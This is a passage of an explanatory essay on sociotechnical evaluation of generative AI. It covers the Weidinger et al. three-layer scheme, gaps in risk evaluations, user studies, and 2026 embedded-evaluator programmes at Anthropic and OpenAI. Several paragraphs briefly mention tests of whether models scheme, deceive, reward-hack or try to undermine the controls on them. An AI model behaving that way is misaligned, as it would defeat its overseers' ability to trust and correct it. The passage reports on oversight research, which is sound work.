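Hendricks helped to develop a broader evaluation scheme in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). Hendricks is the fifth of the paper's thirteen authors, who also include Rieser and Gabriel. The scheme has three layers, each covering more of the setting in which people use a system. Chapter 19 of the assistants report applies this scheme to assistants.

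To study misinformation, for example, researchers at the first layer test the model and count how often it makes false statements. At the second, they study how people interact with it, such as whether users believe the false statements and whether a warning label helps. At the third, they look at wider systems such as the news media, where the effect also depends on whether people have fact-checkers they trust. A model that makes few errors could do more harm than one that makes many, if millions of people believed its errors and the other model's users were experts who checked every answer.

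The scheme borrows from safety engineering. Engineers once tested the parts of a machine separately and added up the results, but that method fails when people can use a system in many different ways. Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI testing needs to move beyond it too. Chapter 19 divides the work according to who knows most. Model developers have the main responsibility for the first layer and product developers for the second. Public bodies are best placed for the third, because they have expertise in areas such as finance and the environment.

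Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation of social and ethical risk that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. They included only evaluations already applied to a generative AI system. Three quarters were for text, only four were for audio, and none were for video, which was a clear gap. Studies of users and of wider effects were rare. Even the better-covered risks had large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent or insult social groups, 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with binary gender and occupation. Few tests existed for risks to privacy, human autonomy or the economy. The team may have missed some evaluations, and the count doesn't measure their quality.

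### What user studies cost and who runs them

Only a study of users could have shown that people overrated TextDavinci's help with crosswords, because the finding compares what people believed with how well they did. Other harms take longer to appear. Chapter 19 gives the examples of trust and relationships, which researchers can study only by following the same people over time. It also warns that the results depend on what researchers measure. For instance, asking people how happy they feel after a conversation captures only part of their well-being.

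Such studies are expensive. They need participants, a working interface, ethical review and staff who can design experiments, and AI companies may lack some of these. A developer can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, but must recruit new participants to repeat a user study. Results also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT was already public when Lee and colleagues' paper on GPT-3 appeared. Chapter 19 suggests giving the work to the teams that already test whether products are easy to use. That would lower the cost, though those teams would have to look for harm as well as ease of use.

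No one seems to have repeated the 2023 count, so it is unclear how many developers had adopted such studies by late 2026. The evidence on outside testing suggests that attention is still mostly on the first layer. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests of long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, all of which concern what the model can or tends to do. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up research inside a company. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace. The study looks at AI in a real workplace, but because that workplace is an AI laboratory, it reveals little about students or patients.

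### When the builder cannot inspect the model

Many companies build assistants on a model they do not own. They send it text over the internet and receive its output, but cannot examine its parameters or training text. Hendricks and Rieser ask who is responsible for ethical problems in that case, and how open the model's developer must be. They leave these questions open, but Chapter 19 offers a partial answer. If a cloud provider supplies a model for education, it should test the model and how people are likely to use it. A company that turns the model into an assistant for students should then test whether the assistant is safe and works in that setting.

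A company that builds an assistant on another company's model depends on that developer for information, which the developer may not provide. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI a score of zero on disclosing how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI names only broad sources, such as public web pages, partners and users. If a tutoring assistant built on one of these models handles a dialect badly, the company that built the assistant can measure the failure but cannot find out whether a filter removed that dialect from the training text.

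In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators more access. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is not enough, because a model may do harm while its developer is still using it internally. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Weidinger and colleagues made the same systems argument, but here it concerns the developer's own staff and controls.

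On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can, however, require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have provided access and tokens.

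OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not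 kept the promise.

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows what closer access can achieve. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how far they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot check it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, but no outsider can repeat an analysis of redacted evidence.

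These arrangements let a few specialists look inside a model on the public's behalf. They do not give that access to a company that builds a tutoring assistant on Claude or GPT, or settle who is responsible if the assistant harms a student. The OpenAI projects run by Apollo and Transluce also focus on deception and loss of control, so they are unlikely to show whether the model works well for speakers of a particular dialect. The company can still find that out without access to the model's parameters, by testing its finished assistant with the students who will use it.
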